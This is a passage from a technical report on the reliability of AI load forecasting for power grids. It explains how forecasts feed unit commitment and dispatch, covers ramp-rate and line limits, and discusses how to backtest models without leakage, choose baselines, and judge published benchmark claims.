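# Reliability and Assurance of AI Load Forecasting for Power Grids, Including Ramp-Rate and Load Limits

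## How load forecasts are used to run a power grid

Load forecasting means predicting how much electric power customers will draw at a future time. Grid operators call this power load, or demand, and measure it in megawatts (MW). Long-term forecasts look months to decades ahead and guide the building of power plants and lines. Short-term forecasts guide the running of existing equipment. *Advanced Load Forecasting* (Blonsky, 2025) defines them as weather-based forecasts that reach hours to weeks ahead. ISO New England operates the grid in six northeastern US states. It has used neural networks, a type of machine learning, to forecast load up to seven days ahead for more than 20 years, according to its chief technologist, Zheng, in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (2025).

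The main users of short-term forecasts are balancing authorities, each of which keeps electricity supply and demand matched in its own area. Some are utilities, and others are independent operators that run a wholesale market but own no power plants or lines. One of these independent operators, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), serves 45 million people in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, according to Campbell's *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (2026).

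### Why supply must match load at every moment

A grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce power at the instant customers use it. Battery capacity is growing fast, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Primer* (2024) still describes storing large quantities of electricity as difficult to do economically.

A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches load. In each of North America's large interconnected grids, generators turn in step and produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When load exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When supply exceeds load, the frequency rises. Low frequency causes vibration that can damage turbines, so many generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage. Each disconnection deepens the shortage, and the Department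 of Energy's *The Role of a Balancing Authority* describes how this cycle can end in a grid-wide blackout.

Some protection against a fall in frequency is automatic. The momentum of the machines slows the fall for roughly the first 12 seconds. Governors, which work like cruise control on a car, then raise each generator's output over the first minute. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), stresses that governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. Restoring it takes more output from generators that are already running or can start quickly, and operators use a load forecast to decide hours beforehand how many of those will be available.

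### One forecast through a day

If the weather forecast for 5 p.m. on a hot weekday in MISO's area is one degree too low, the load forecast can be off by up to 2,000 MW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors (MISO, 2024). Several decisions rely on a forecast of the 5 p.m. load before that hour arrives. *Regulation Reserve Forecasting at MISO* (Ross) matches each forecast to a decision, and the lead times come from MISO's slides.

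| Decision | Lead time | Load figure it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward commitment | More than 16 hours | Hourly forecast, up to seven days out |
| Day-ahead market | The day before | Market participants' own bids and offers |
| Intraday commitment | 4 to 16 hours | Hourly and five-minute forecasts |
| Look-ahead commitment | Under 3 hours | Hourly and five-minute forecasts |
| Economic dispatch | Five minutes | Five-minute forecast |
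| Automatic generation control | Repeats every four seconds | None; it uses measurements |

**Unit commitment** is the decision about which generators to start, and when. It has to be made early because many plants are slow to start, must then run for a minimum time, and cannot go below a minimum output. A utility that commits a unit also takes on its start-up costs before the unit has sold any power, according to LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities*. In a market area, buyers first bid for the next day's energy and generators offer to supply it. The grid operator then checks the result against the load forecast. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, may then schedule additional generators, and MISO does the same in what it calls the Reliability Assessment Commitment.

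At this stage, forecasting too low is usually worse than forecasting too high. MISO's *Energy and Operating Reserve Markets Business Practices Manual* (2022) warns that a low forecast can leave too little capacity and force emergency procedures, while a high one can commit too many generators and add "uplift", payments that cover the part of a generator's costs that market prices do not. An over-forecast therefore mostly adds cost, but it can also cause physical problems on a mild night, when the surplus generators cannot go below their minimum output.

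In the example, MISO has now committed up to 2,000 MW too little for 5 p.m. Operating reserve, the capacity that operators hold back for forecast errors and equipment failures, may cover the gap. MISO also refreshes its hourly forecast every 15 minutes, so the error starts to shrink during a warm morning. At noon MISO still has time to start plants that need a few hours. By 3 p.m. it is limited to fast gas turbines, which cost more to run, so the shortfall becomes more expensive to cover the later MISO finds it. If the forecast is too high, the operator can cancel units that have not yet started, but it cannot recover the start-up money already spent.

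**Economic dispatch** then sets each running generator's output every five minutes to meet the forecast load at the lowest cost. Because the forecast looks only minutes ahead, its errors are usually small. There are also few ways to correct them, since dispatch can only adjust units that are already running or can start within minutes, and each unit can change its output only so fast. If the forecast is too low, generators produce too little power and the operator draws on reserves. If it is too high, they produce too much and have to reduce output.

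Between dispatch runs, **automatic generation control** makes the corrections. It works on the area control error (ACE), a balancing authority's momentary mismatch between supply and demand, adjusted for frequency. Leaving out small corrections for meter and clock errors, NERC's formula is:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Net outflow is the power leaving the area over lines to its neighbors, so imports count as negative. B is the frequency bias, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, which sets how much support the area owes its neighbors when the frequency strays. In a NERC example, an authority with a bias of −50 has bought 300 MW and is drawing 310 MW while the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The flow term is −310 − (−300) = −10 MW. The frequency term is 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −5 MW. ACE is −10 − (−5) = −5 MW, so the authority should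 generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high, because its 10 MW shortfall is larger than the 5 MW reduction it owes to help bring the frequency down.

This formula contains no forecast, so automatic control counteracts a forecast error the same way it counteracts a failed power plant. A poor five-minute forecast therefore does no visible harm as long as enough fast-moving generation remains to absorb the error. Earlier commitment decisions determine how much is available.

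**Load shedding**, the deliberate disconnection of customers, is the last resort. The Department of Energy describes three alert levels before and during a shortage. At level 1, the balancing authority calls on all available supply regardless of cost. At level 2, it cuts power to large industrial customers whose contracts allow it, and usually asks the public to use less. At level 3, it orders utilities to disconnect ordinary customers, often in rotation. If the grid's frequency falls too far to wait for an order, separate relays disconnect customers within seconds. In February 2021, the Texas operator, ERCOT, had utilities rotate outages over three days. A large loss of generation in extreme cold caused that emergency, so it illustrates the consequences of a shortage more than those of a forecasting error.

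### Net load and the evening ramp

Wind and solar output depends on the weather, and other power plants have to supply the rest of the load. Operators therefore track net load, which is load minus wind and solar output. Rooftop solar is on the customer's side of the meter, so operators usually see its output as lower load.

Solar power makes net load fall around noon, sometimes so far that there is a risk of too much generation, and then climb steeply as the sun sets while people are still using power. FERC reproduces a chart in which California's grid operator projected a climb of about 13,000 MW in three hours by 2020. The projection is old, but it shows the scale of the climb, an average of about 72 MW per minute.

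When net load climbs that steeply, the timing of a forecast matters as much as the size of its peak. A forecast that gets the evening peak exactly right but puts it half an hour late is about 2,200 MW too low for much of the climb. The net-load forecast also combines the errors of the load, wind and solar forecasts, and a cloudy, humid evening can make all three add up. Campbell lists the net-load ramp among MISO's operational risks, next to large new loads such as data centers.

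### Ramp rates, equipment ratings and customer limits

People in the industry use the word "limit" for several different things, and a forecast error can run into any of them separately.

A **ramp rate** is how fast power changes, in MW per minute, and for a generator it is how fast output can change. A unit running at 300 MW that can raise its output by 5 MW per minute will reach only 450 MW in half an hour, even if the grid needs 500 MW from it by then. A fleet can have plenty of total capacity and still be unable to raise output fast enough to replace the solar power lost at sunset.

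The **load limit** of a line, transformer or feeder is the most power, in MW, that it may carry. Current heats a line, so the metal stretches and the line sags toward trees. Owners therefore give each line a thermal rating, which can vary with the season, and often a higher emergency rating that applies for only two or four hours. Voltage and stability can limit a line's flow to less than its thermal rating. The lowest of these limits is the system operating limit, beyond which operators no longer regard the grid as secure. Operators must also leave enough spare capacity to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to survive the loss of its most important generator or line without overloading the remaining equipment. After such a loss, FERC gives operators at most 30 minutes to return to normal limits.

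A load limit can also apply to a customer. A factory's or data center's connection agreement typically caps how much power the site may draw, often because the local transformer and feeder were built for that amount. The agreement may also set a ramp-rate limit, which restricts how fast the draw can change. A customer can stay under its cap while the regional line that feeds it is overloaded, because its neighbors use the same line.

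### How a learned forecaster works

A learned forecaster is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by comparing the formula's results with past load.

MISO's load forecasting models use recent and historical load, data from market participants, the season, the type of day (load on a Tuesday is very different from load on a public holiday), and a weather forecast. The weather inputs are temperature, dew point as a measure of humidity, wind speed, cloud cover, minutes of sunshine, and rain.

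To train the model, the computer takes several years of past hours, calculates a load for each from the inputs, compares the results with the actual loads, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. It repeats this until further adjustment no longer reduces the error on hours it has kept out of training. The trained model forecasts a load in MW for each future interval, and some models also give a range. A model trained on measured temperatures but run on predicted ones will be less accurate in service than it looked in development.

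**Regression** is the simplest family of models. It adds up weighted inputs, such as a set number of MW for each degree, for a weekday and for 6 p.m. Since both heating and cooling raise load, modelers usually give hot and cold weather separate slopes. An engineer can read every weight and spot an absurd one. However, ESIG's *Load, Weather and Renewables in Probabilistic Modeling*, a set of planning slides, reports that a regression fitted to five years of data tends to underestimate load at temperatures that did not occur in those years. The remedy there was a separate line fitted to the extremes.

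**Tree ensembles** are made up of decision trees. Each tree sorts past hours by a series of if-then questions (is it above 30 degrees, is it a weekday, is it after 4 p.m.) and forecasts the average load of the past hours whose answers match those for the hour being forecast. A single tree is crude, so a random forest builds many on different parts of the data and combines their forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as more accurate and robust than a single tree. Trees easily capture how conditions interact, such as humidity mattering only when it is hot. But a random forest averages past loads, so it cannot predict a load higher than the highest in its training data. This is a serious defect on record-breaking days, and developers often get around it by having the trees forecast the change from a simpler baseline.

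**Neural networks** pass the inputs through layers that each compute weighted sums and apply a nonlinear function, which lets them fit curved relationships without anyone specifying their shape in advance. According to *Targeted Residual Analysis*, researchers began trying them on load in the 1980s, some dismissed them as a possible fad in the 1990s, and utilities had adopted them widely by the early 2000s. Itron, a vendor of forecasting software, explains that an hour ahead they rely on the latest load values, while a day ahead they behave more like a flexible regression on the other inputs. ISO New England's accuracy goal for its short-term forecasts is an error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. The higher summer figure fits MISO's finding that summer load is the most sensitive to temperature. The drawback of neural networks is that they are hard to interpret, and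 ERCOT observes that power engineers hesitate to trust recommendations from models whose workings they cannot follow.

**Pretrained time-series models**, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, are the newest family of forecasting models. Their developers train one large network on many series from unrelated fields. A user then gives it the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast with little or no further training. This is attractive for a new substation with only weeks of data. It is less obviously useful for a balancing authority with decades of its own records, particularly since the early versions worked mainly from a series' own history and load depends heavily on tomorrow's weather.

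MISO combines neural networks with linear regression to forecast load. Its short-term forecast gives load in five-minute steps for the next six hours and updates every five minutes, using load readings that arrive every two seconds. Its medium-term forecast gives hourly values for seven days. Staff can adjust the result by hand before it goes out to customers, who send back comments. Campbell, who manages operations risk assessment at MISO, wrote in June 2026 that the traditional methodology was "no longer sustainable" in such a changeable environment. MISO is now giving operators uncertainty estimates along with the forecast.

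### The forecast estimates, and dispatch and operators enforce

These models estimate load but do not keep a line within its rating or a generator within its ramp rate, and even a good estimate is often low. For the peak forecasts that utilities submit to its capacity auction, MISO requires a 50% probability that load will not exceed the forecast, so a perfectly calibrated forecast of this kind is too low half the time.

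The limits enter elsewhere. MISO's *Energy and Operating Reserve Markets Business Practices Manual* (2018) lists forecast load as one input to the commitment process, with reserve requirements and facility ratings as separate items. Dispatch has the same structure, which Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, writes as an optimization. In simplified form:

minimize the total cost of generation, Σ c(P)
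subject to: at every point on the network, generation minus net outflow = load
and: every output and every line flow stays within its limits

Here P is each generator's output and c(P) its cost. The load in the second line is the forecast. The limits in the third line are fixed constraints that the solution must meet regardless of cost, although in practice operators allow violations at a very high penalty price so that the calculation always returns a result. If the grid is still at risk of exceeding a limit, operators intervene. Under MISO's transmission emergency procedure, transmission operators retain the authority to relieve an overload themselves, by shedding load if necessary.

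Still, the calculation protects the grid only at the forecast load. Suppose a town takes its power over lines that can safely bring in 500 MW, and has a local plant that needs four hours to start. The forecast for the evening peak is 480 MW, so the commitment run leaves the plant off and still meets every constraint. The load then reaches 530 MW. Dispatch detects the overload but has no local generator running that it can turn up, so the operator must either rely on the lines' emergency rating until the plant starts or disconnect 30 MW of load.

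## Testing a forecasting model on past data

The town in the last example faced a cut of 30 MW because its forecast was 50 MW too low. Whether the operator should have relied on that forecast depends on how often the model misses by that much. The usual way to find out is a backtest, which runs the model on past days and compares its forecasts with the actual load. A backtest can easily understate the error the model will have in service, because historical data contain information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. If any of it reaches the model, the measured error will be too low.

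### Fixing the decision, the horizon and the issue time

A test on past data starts with the decision the forecast will support, because that decision determines which hours the model must predict and when the forecast is due. For example, an operator running the commitment check after the day-ahead market may need a forecast at 10 a.m. for every hour of the next day. That period begins 14 hours after the forecast is due and ends 38 hours after it. In the test, the model may use only data that was available by 10 a.m.

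Many published tests are less strict because their "day-ahead" forecast covers the 24 hours right after the model's last load reading. If those 24 hours start at midnight, the model has 14 hours of readings, including the whole evening peak, that an operator forecasting at 10 a.m. the day before did not have.

*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) sets stricter rules for a live test in six European market zones, and a backtest can use the same rules. Every model runs at 11:30 a.m., half an hour before the market closes, with load readings only up to 10:30 because the data take about an hour to appear. Forecasts that arrive after the close do not count. Each forecast covers the next day in local time, which has 23 or 25 hours when the clocks change.

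### Cleaning the load history

Recorded load can differ from what customers wanted to use, and a model trained on the raw record learns the difference as if it were customer behavior.

**Meter faults** are the simplest case. Most public US tests use hourly data that balancing authorities report to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). According to the documentation for Catalyst Cooperative's *core eia930 hourly operations*, demand in this data is calculated as metered generation minus the net flow to neighboring areas. A bad reading at a power plant or on a line to a neighbor therefore shows up as a change in load. *Bellwether* (2026), a public analysis of three US balancing authorities, includes an hourly California reading of 11,819 MW, with readings near 29,900 MW in the hours before and after. No grid loses and regains 60% of its load in two hours, so the project's screen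 marked the reading as a reporting error.

That screen needs the hour after the suspect one, which a live system does not yet have for its newest reading. A backtest should apply each check and fill each gap using only the data that would have been available at the time. Filling a missing hour with the average of its two neighbors is harmless in old training data, but it gives the model future information if the gap falls at the issue time.

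**Outages and load shedding** lower recorded load when customers want power most. If the Texas record for February 2021 goes into training unchanged, the model learns that extreme cold reduces load. ERCOT's *Load* page has a table of load shedding that a modeler can use as a starting point for adding the missing megawatts back. The result is an estimate, because homes that have lost heat draw more than usual when power returns. Where no good estimate exists, it is safer to leave those hours out of training and report the model's error both with and without them.

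In **demand response**, customers cut their use for payment or to avoid a charge. Whether to add the cut back to the recorded load depends on what the forecast is for. If the operator orders the cut, the modeler should add it back, because the operator needs to know the full load before deciding whether to order it. If customers cut use on their own initiative, the modeler should use the recorded load, because the operator only has to supply what remains. Grid Status (2025), a grid data company, described strikingly flat summer peaks in ERCOT, as customers cut their use in the hours that set their transmission charges. It attributed much of the resulting forecast gap to cryptocurrency miners.

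How a data series defines load can matter more than faults in the data. In the Netherlands, Genov and colleagues found that the load series on the European data platform leaves out load supplied by small solar installations, so it showed about 6 GW at a sunny midday when total consumption was 17 GW. For its plots of seasonal peaks, PJM's *seasonal plots daily peak and weather* adds estimated rooftop solar output to the observed load and, in four zones, removes data center load. Either definition can be right for some purpose, but the training data, the test data and any rival forecast must use the same one.

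Load figures also change after publication. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes two versions of the load in 36 European zones, one that operators report within an hour and a settled one that arrives up to three months later, after re-metering. A backtest should give the model the early version as input, since that is all it will have in service, and score its forecasts against the settled one. Archives often keep only the latest values, so a developer who expects to run backtests should start saving the early ones now.

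Weather records also need checking. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), a study of homes in Erbil, Iraq, found that recorded weather did not improve the forecasts. But most of the weather record looked like one year's sequence reused for other years, and much summer cooling may have run on private generators that the meters did not cover. Without checking for these problems, someone could have concluded that temperature does not affect electricity demand in a desert city.

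### Running a rolling-origin test

A rolling-origin test steps through past data in order. At each step, the model trains only on earlier data and forecasts the next period.

A modeler with five years of hourly data can train on the first three years and test on the last two, refitting the model every month and forecasting once a day. The first fit uses months 1 to 36, and the resulting model issues a forecast every day of month 37. The second uses months 1 to 37 and covers month 38. The 24th and last uses months 1 to 59 and covers month 60. Two years of daily forecasts give 730 forecasts of 24 hours each, or 17,520 scored hours (24 more if there is a leap day). The modeler can also drop the oldest month at each refit, which helps if the load is changing quickly but removes examples of rare weather.

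Settings such as the number of trees or the length of the load history should be chosen using only the training data. A common approach is to hold back the last months before each test period and compare settings on them. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) used 42 days for this comparison, left a gap of 168 hours, and tested on the next 42 days. The longest forecasts reached a week ahead, so without the gap, the actual values for a forecast made on the last day of the comparison period would have fallen inside the test period.

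Changing a model after seeing its test results makes the test unreliable, and most developers do it at least once. The remedy is to hold back a final period of data and score the model on it only after the design is fixed.

A test that runs one forecast a day, always starting at the same hour, cannot separate the effect of the time of day from the effect of lead time, because an hour such as 5 p.m. always has the same lead time. The first version of the *Bellwether* analysis confused the two and named the wrong hours as the hardest to forecast. Starting forecasts at four different times of day fixed the problem. The distinction matters for forecasts that refresh all day, but not for a single decision always made at 10 a.m.

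A random split of the hours can make a model look more accurate than it will be in service. Suppose a modeler trains on a random 60% of the five years' hours and tests on the rest. Load at 3 p.m. is usually close to load at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., and the chance that at least one of those two hours is in the training set is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. On average, the training set contains more than 14 hours of each test day. If its inputs include the date or recent load, a flexible model can match each test hour to training hours from the same day and fill in the missing load, which is much easier than predicting tomorrow's. The random split also lets the model train on the fifth year and be tested on the fourth, so growth in load, which causes errors in service, causes almost none in the test.

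### Using only the weather forecast that existed

The most common data leak can occur even when the test keeps the data in chronological order. The modeler gives the model the measured temperature for each hour it is predicting, but in service the model would have only a weather forecast.

In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) tested how information about the next day affects forecast error. One of their models was Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series model from Amazon (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025, *Chronos-2*). They trained it further on each grid's own data, then made day-ahead forecasts with no information about the next day, with the exact future inputs, and with random errors added to those inputs. They based the size of the errors on how far a simple statistical model missed each input.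 The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the miss as a percentage of load.

| Data set | No future inputs | Exact future inputs | Inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 3.23% | 1.67% | 2.46% |
| Unnamed utility | 2.69% | 1.99% | 2.58% |
| California | 2.55% | 2.13% | 2.60% |

The utility is the clearest case because temperature was its only such input. Exact temperatures cut the error by about a quarter, but nearly all of that gain disappeared with imperfect temperatures. In California, the model did slightly worse with imperfect inputs than with none. In New England, about half of the gain remained, but the inputs there included the operator's day-ahead load estimate, which had no added error.

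The loss in a real control room could be larger or smaller. The added errors were independent from hour to hour, whereas a real weather forecast tends to be wrong in the same direction all afternoon. Professional weather forecasts are also better than a simple statistical model. But the test shows that using exact weather can change which model does better. TimesNet, a neural network that Kaljevic and colleagues trained from scratch, did worse than Chronos-2 on all three data sets with exact inputs and better on all three with the added errors.

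Archived weather forecasts prevent this leak if the modeler uses a run that was already available when the load forecast was due. Weather centers start a new run of their models every few hours, and archives label each run by its start time, but users receive it hours later. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) checked 128,656 archived runs, already converted to wind, solar and demand forecasts, against two auction deadlines in Great Britain. For six of ten weather-model configurations, the obvious rule of taking the latest run that started before the deadline chose an unpublished run on more than 99% of days at one of the deadlines.

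Daylight saving time can cause a test on past data to use weather forecasts that had not yet arrived. The US weather service's global model, GFS, took a median of 3.6 hours to reach the vendor's clients, so the run that started at 06:00 universal time (UTC) arrived at about 09:36 UTC. Britain's day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 local time, which is 09:50 UTC in winter and 08:50 UTC in summer. The assumption that the 06:00 run arrived before the auction closed was wrong on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days.

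The 10 a.m. forecast in the example is made at 15:00 UTC, since the US East Coast is five hours behind UTC in winter. The latest GFS run started at 12:00 and, with the same delay, arrives at about 15:36, so the test has to use the 06:00 run. Alfalah recommends selecting runs by their recorded publication time and allowing a few minutes to process the data. A stricter rule uses only runs whose values were final by the deadline, because values keep changing after first publication and archives keep only the final ones.

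The wrongly chosen runs changed the apparent accuracy by between −9% and +24%, depending on the variable, weather model and season. A modeler therefore cannot correct a leaky test with a fixed adjustment.

The model should also train on archived weather forecasts, so that it learns how much weight to give them. *Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Energy Demand Forecasting*, a New England demonstration, trained its model on after-the-fact weather analyses instead and then had to substitute forecasts in the live version.

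### Choosing what to compare against

A 3% error is hard to judge without another forecast to compare it with. Repeating the load from the same hour last week needs no training and captures the daily and weekly pattern, so a model is worth running only if it clearly beats that forecast.

The last-week forecast is sometimes too easy a baseline to beat. ChandraMohan compared the same forecasts from two pretrained models with different baselines on eight load series. In one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, Amazon's Chronos-Bolt model had an average error 41% below that of the last-week forecast. The error reduction was only 10.5% against a better simple forecast, selected using earlier data from a short list that included repeating yesterday's load and blending yesterday's with last week's. Across all the day-ahead cases, the model's median error reduction fell from 36.1% to 18.4% when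 the baseline changed.

Repeating yesterday's load is a more accurate forecast than repeating last week's on some grids and a less accurate one on others. In the *Bellwether* analysis, repeating the previous day was more accurate in California, in Texas and in PacifiCorp's eastern area. In the European test by Genov and colleagues, it gave nearly twice the error of repeating the previous week. Running both baselines and reporting the stronger takes almost no extra effort.

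To judge whether a new model is worth paying for, an operator should compare it with the model now in use, running both through the same rolling-origin test with the same inputs. The comparison should also include the forecasts actually issued, because staff often adjust the current model's output by hand. If the new model beats the old one but not the adjusted forecasts, the staff's adjustments improved accuracy at least as much as switching models would have.

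The operator's published forecast is the hardest of the three to beat and the easiest to misuse. EIA (2022) instructs balancing authorities to report each day the hourly demand forecast they made the day before, so a public record exists for many US grids. The quality of these forecasts varies. In the *Bellwether* figures, PacifiCorp's published forecast for its eastern area was less accurate than repeating the previous day's demand. The cause may be the forecast itself or the way the company reports it. California's published forecast diverged from its recorded demand around midday. The project could not explain why and left that comparison out.

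### Testing whether a difference exceeds chance

Two models will never have exactly the same error over two years, and some of the difference is luck. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test, named after the two economists who proposed it in 1995. For each day t, take the average absolute error of the old model and subtract that of the new one:

d(t) = error of old model − error of new model

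Then divide the mean of these differences by an estimate of its own uncertainty:

DM = mean(d) ÷ √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of days, h is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance of d with its own value k days earlier. For forecasts issued at 10 a.m. for the next day, h is 2 and the formula needs γ₁, because each forecast goes out before the day covered by the previous one is over. If the two models are equally accurate, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

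Suppose that over 730 days the new model's error is 25 MW lower on average, that d has a variance of 90,000 (a standard deviation of 300 MW), and that γ₁ is 27,000. Then the denominator is √[(90,000 + 54,000) ÷ 730] = 14.0, and DM is 1.78, which suggests an improvement but falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Without the γ₁ term, the denominator would be 11.1 and DM would be 2.25, which would pass the threshold and lead the developer to report an improvement. Treating the 17,520 hours as independent would overstate the evidence much more, since a model that is too low at 2 p.m. is probably too low at 3 p.m. Heat waves last several days, so it is wise to include about a week of covariances.

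A block bootstrap does the same job with fewer assumptions. It resamples blocks of consecutive days at random, thousands of times, and checks how often the model with the lower error changes. ChandraMohan did this with one-week and two-week blocks, and called a result clear only if both agreed. Chronos-2 had a lower week-ahead error than Chronos-Bolt in 24 of 30 cases, but the difference was clear in only 12.

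Neither method corrects for testing many models. If a developer compares twenty models with the current one and all are equally good, on average one will pass at the 5% level by chance. A real difference can also be too small to matter. ChandraMohan called a gain meaningful only if it lowered the error by at least 5%, but an operator would do better to base that threshold on the cost of reserves.

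### Five neural architectures on six US grids

*Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (Hong, Lee and Shi, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of trained neural networks on US data. It covers two transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer, which weigh all parts of the input against each other, and two state space models, PowerMamba and S-Mamba, which carry a compressed memory forward through time. It also covers an LSTM, an older network that works step by step. Each model used ten days of hourly load to predict the next 24 to 168 hours for California, New England, MISO, PJM, Texas and New York. The data ran from 2022 to 2025 and were split in time order, with the last 15% for testing. The test period is therefore about seven months and does not cover every season.

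With only load history as input, PatchTST had the lowest average MAPE over all grids and horizons, 5.59%, followed closely by PowerMamba (5.72%) and S-Mamba (5.80%). The LSTM was last at 6.83%. Errors grew quickly with the horizon. In MISO, PatchTST's error rose from 2.37% at 24 hours to 5.66% at a week. Accuracy depended more on the grid than on the model's architecture. The lowest 24-hour error in New England was 5.86%, more than twice MISO's 2.33%.

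The second experiment added weather at the 24-hour horizon. The table shows the lowest MAPE among the five models in each case, next to the operators' published figures where Hong and colleagues cite them.

| Grid | Load history only | With observed weather | Operator's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3.12% | 3.19% | |
| New England | 5.86% | 3.62% | about 2.1% |
| MISO | 2.33% | 2.11% | |
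| PJM | 2.97% | 2.73% | about 1.9% |
| Texas | 2.85% | 1.96% | about 2.7% |
| New York | 4.25% | 3.11% | |

Weather data helped most in New England, Texas and New York. It did little for MISO, whose large area averages out local weather, and in mild California it made three of the five models worse. iTransformer improved the most, by 1.62 percentage points on average, compared with 0.52 for PatchTST. Part of that gain came from correcting a weakness, because iTransformer works by comparing several input series and does poorly when load is the only one. Adding only the hour and day, without weather data, also improved it.

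Hong and colleagues state that they used observed weather rather than forecasts, so the Texas figure of 1.96% does not show that the model would beat ERCOT's own 2.7%. The operators' figures also come from other years. The paper describes the weather experiment as a rolling-origin test with its own dates, yet the experiment's load-only errors match those from the fixed split to the second decimal for every model on all six grids. If the weather runs did cover different dates, some of the gain comes from the difference between periods. Each model also ran with only one random seed and no significance test, so the narrow gaps between the top three designs do not show which is best. The large gap in New England between results with and without weather data is probably real.

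### Pretrained models against operators' forecasts

Hong and colleagues left out pretrained models. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with two kinds of tree ensemble on 54 energy data sets, which cover heat, prices and solar output as well as load. The pretrained models did better without any training on those data sets, even though the ensembles were tuned to each one. Chronos-2 had a median normalized error of 0.472, against 0.611 for the better ensemble. The benchmark did not include a grid operator's forecast.

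In the EnergyBench live test, Genov and colleagues compared pretrained models with the load forecasts that grid operators in Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany had published before the market closed. The test ran from 16 October to 2 November 2026. It avoids data leaks because the models run before the loads they predict occur. The two closest models, Timestral and t0-gamma, had 6% and 4% more error than the operators, a gap that could be due to chance. Their error was 1 to 11% lower than the operators' in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, but 41 to 59% higher in France. This is a strong result for models that need no local training, but it comes from 18 autumn days.

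Weather forecasts changed these models' load errors only slightly, by −13% to +4%, but cut their wind and solar errors by more than half. The small effect on load seems to conflict with the large improvements from weather forecasts in New England and Texas. The test covered October in Western Europe, when the weather is mild, so it cannot show how the models would perform in a cold snap or a heat wave.

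Local history still matters for models trained from scratch. A tree ensemble trained on only 28 days of data had a slightly higher load error than a forecast that repeated last week's load. With two years of data, its error was about 30% below that baseline.

Pretraining can also leak test data, because the model may have trained on the period that the backtest uses. ChandraMohan could not rule this out for some Portuguese meters. Kaljevic and colleagues checked the developers' published lists of training data and found none of their own three data sets there. Testing on data newer than the model is the surest protection.

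### The claim of beating six of seven US operators

In April 2026 the developer tylergibbs1 announced a version of Chronos-2 further trained on seven years of US load, in *Open load forecasts that beat US grid operators*. Over 2025 the model had a lower average error than the operators' own day-ahead forecasts on six of the seven largest US grids. The code is in the GitHub repository *surge*, and Tylerbry1 published the model's weights and documentation in *surge-fm-v3*.

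According to the model card, the test used observed airport temperatures for the hours the model was predicting. The developer calls this the upper bound on performance and expects the MAPE to be 10 to 20% worse with a real weather forecast. For comparison, the extra training on US data had reduced the error on these seven grids by about 9% relative to the unmodified Chronos-2.

The card also gives the average error in megawatts. The last column below adds the full 20%, assuming this error grows in proportion.

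| Grid | Model | Operator | Model plus 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 1,937 | 3,297 | 2,324 |
| California | 652 | 2,098 | 782 |
| Southwest Power Pool | 896 | 2,590 | 1,075 |
| MISO | 1,450 | 1,786 | 1,740 |
| Texas | 1,215 | 1,366 | 1,458 |
| New York | 501 | 560 | 601 |
| New England | 577 | 306 | 692 |

With that allowance, the operators' forecasts beat the model's in Texas and New York, and MISO is nearly a tie. With a 10% allowance, the model still wins narrowly in both Texas and New York. Its two widest wins, in California and the Southwest Power Pool (a grid in the central US), were against published operator forecasts that were worse than repeating yesterday's load. An operator using such forecasts would constantly have trouble scheduling generators, so the published forecasts probably define load differently from the recorded demand. California's midday mismatch in the *Bellwether*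 data also suggests this.

PJM is the remaining grid where the model beats the operator's forecast by a wide margin, but its figures are inconsistent. The model card lists a MAPE of 1.22% and an average error of 1,937 MW, which together imply a typical load of nearly 159,000 MW. That is more than the 150,400 MW that Hong and colleagues list as PJM's peak. For the other six grids, the two measures imply a plausible load. A few false spikes in the recorded PJM load could explain the discrepancy, and they would inflate both the operator's error and the model's.

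The model also had a timing advantage because it predicted 24 hours at a time from the latest load readings, while the operators had issued their forecasts the day before. In the *Bellwether* analysis, which gave Chronos-Bolt no weather data, ERCOT's published forecast had an error of 2.2%, compared with 3.1% for Chronos-Bolt.

The developer has published the code and the comparison script, so a fair rerun is possible. It would replace the airport temperatures with archived weather forecasts that were public when each operator issued its load forecast, use no load readings from after that time, and check the recorded load for false readings before scoring.

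## Measuring errors and uncertainty

Even a fair rerun would have to condense thousands of hourly misses into a score. Most of the comparisons above use MAPE, whose formula is:

MAPE = (100 ÷ n) × Σ |actual − forecast| ÷ actual

Here n is the number of hours, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. Using percentages makes errors comparable between large and small grids. But two models with the same MAPE can pose very different risks, and MAPE alone is not enough to decide how much spare capacity a forecast needs.

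### What MAPE hides

Suppose load is a constant 20,000 MW for 100 hours. Model A is 2% too high in every hour. Model B is 1% too high in 48 hours, 1% too low in 47, and 21% too low in the other five.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
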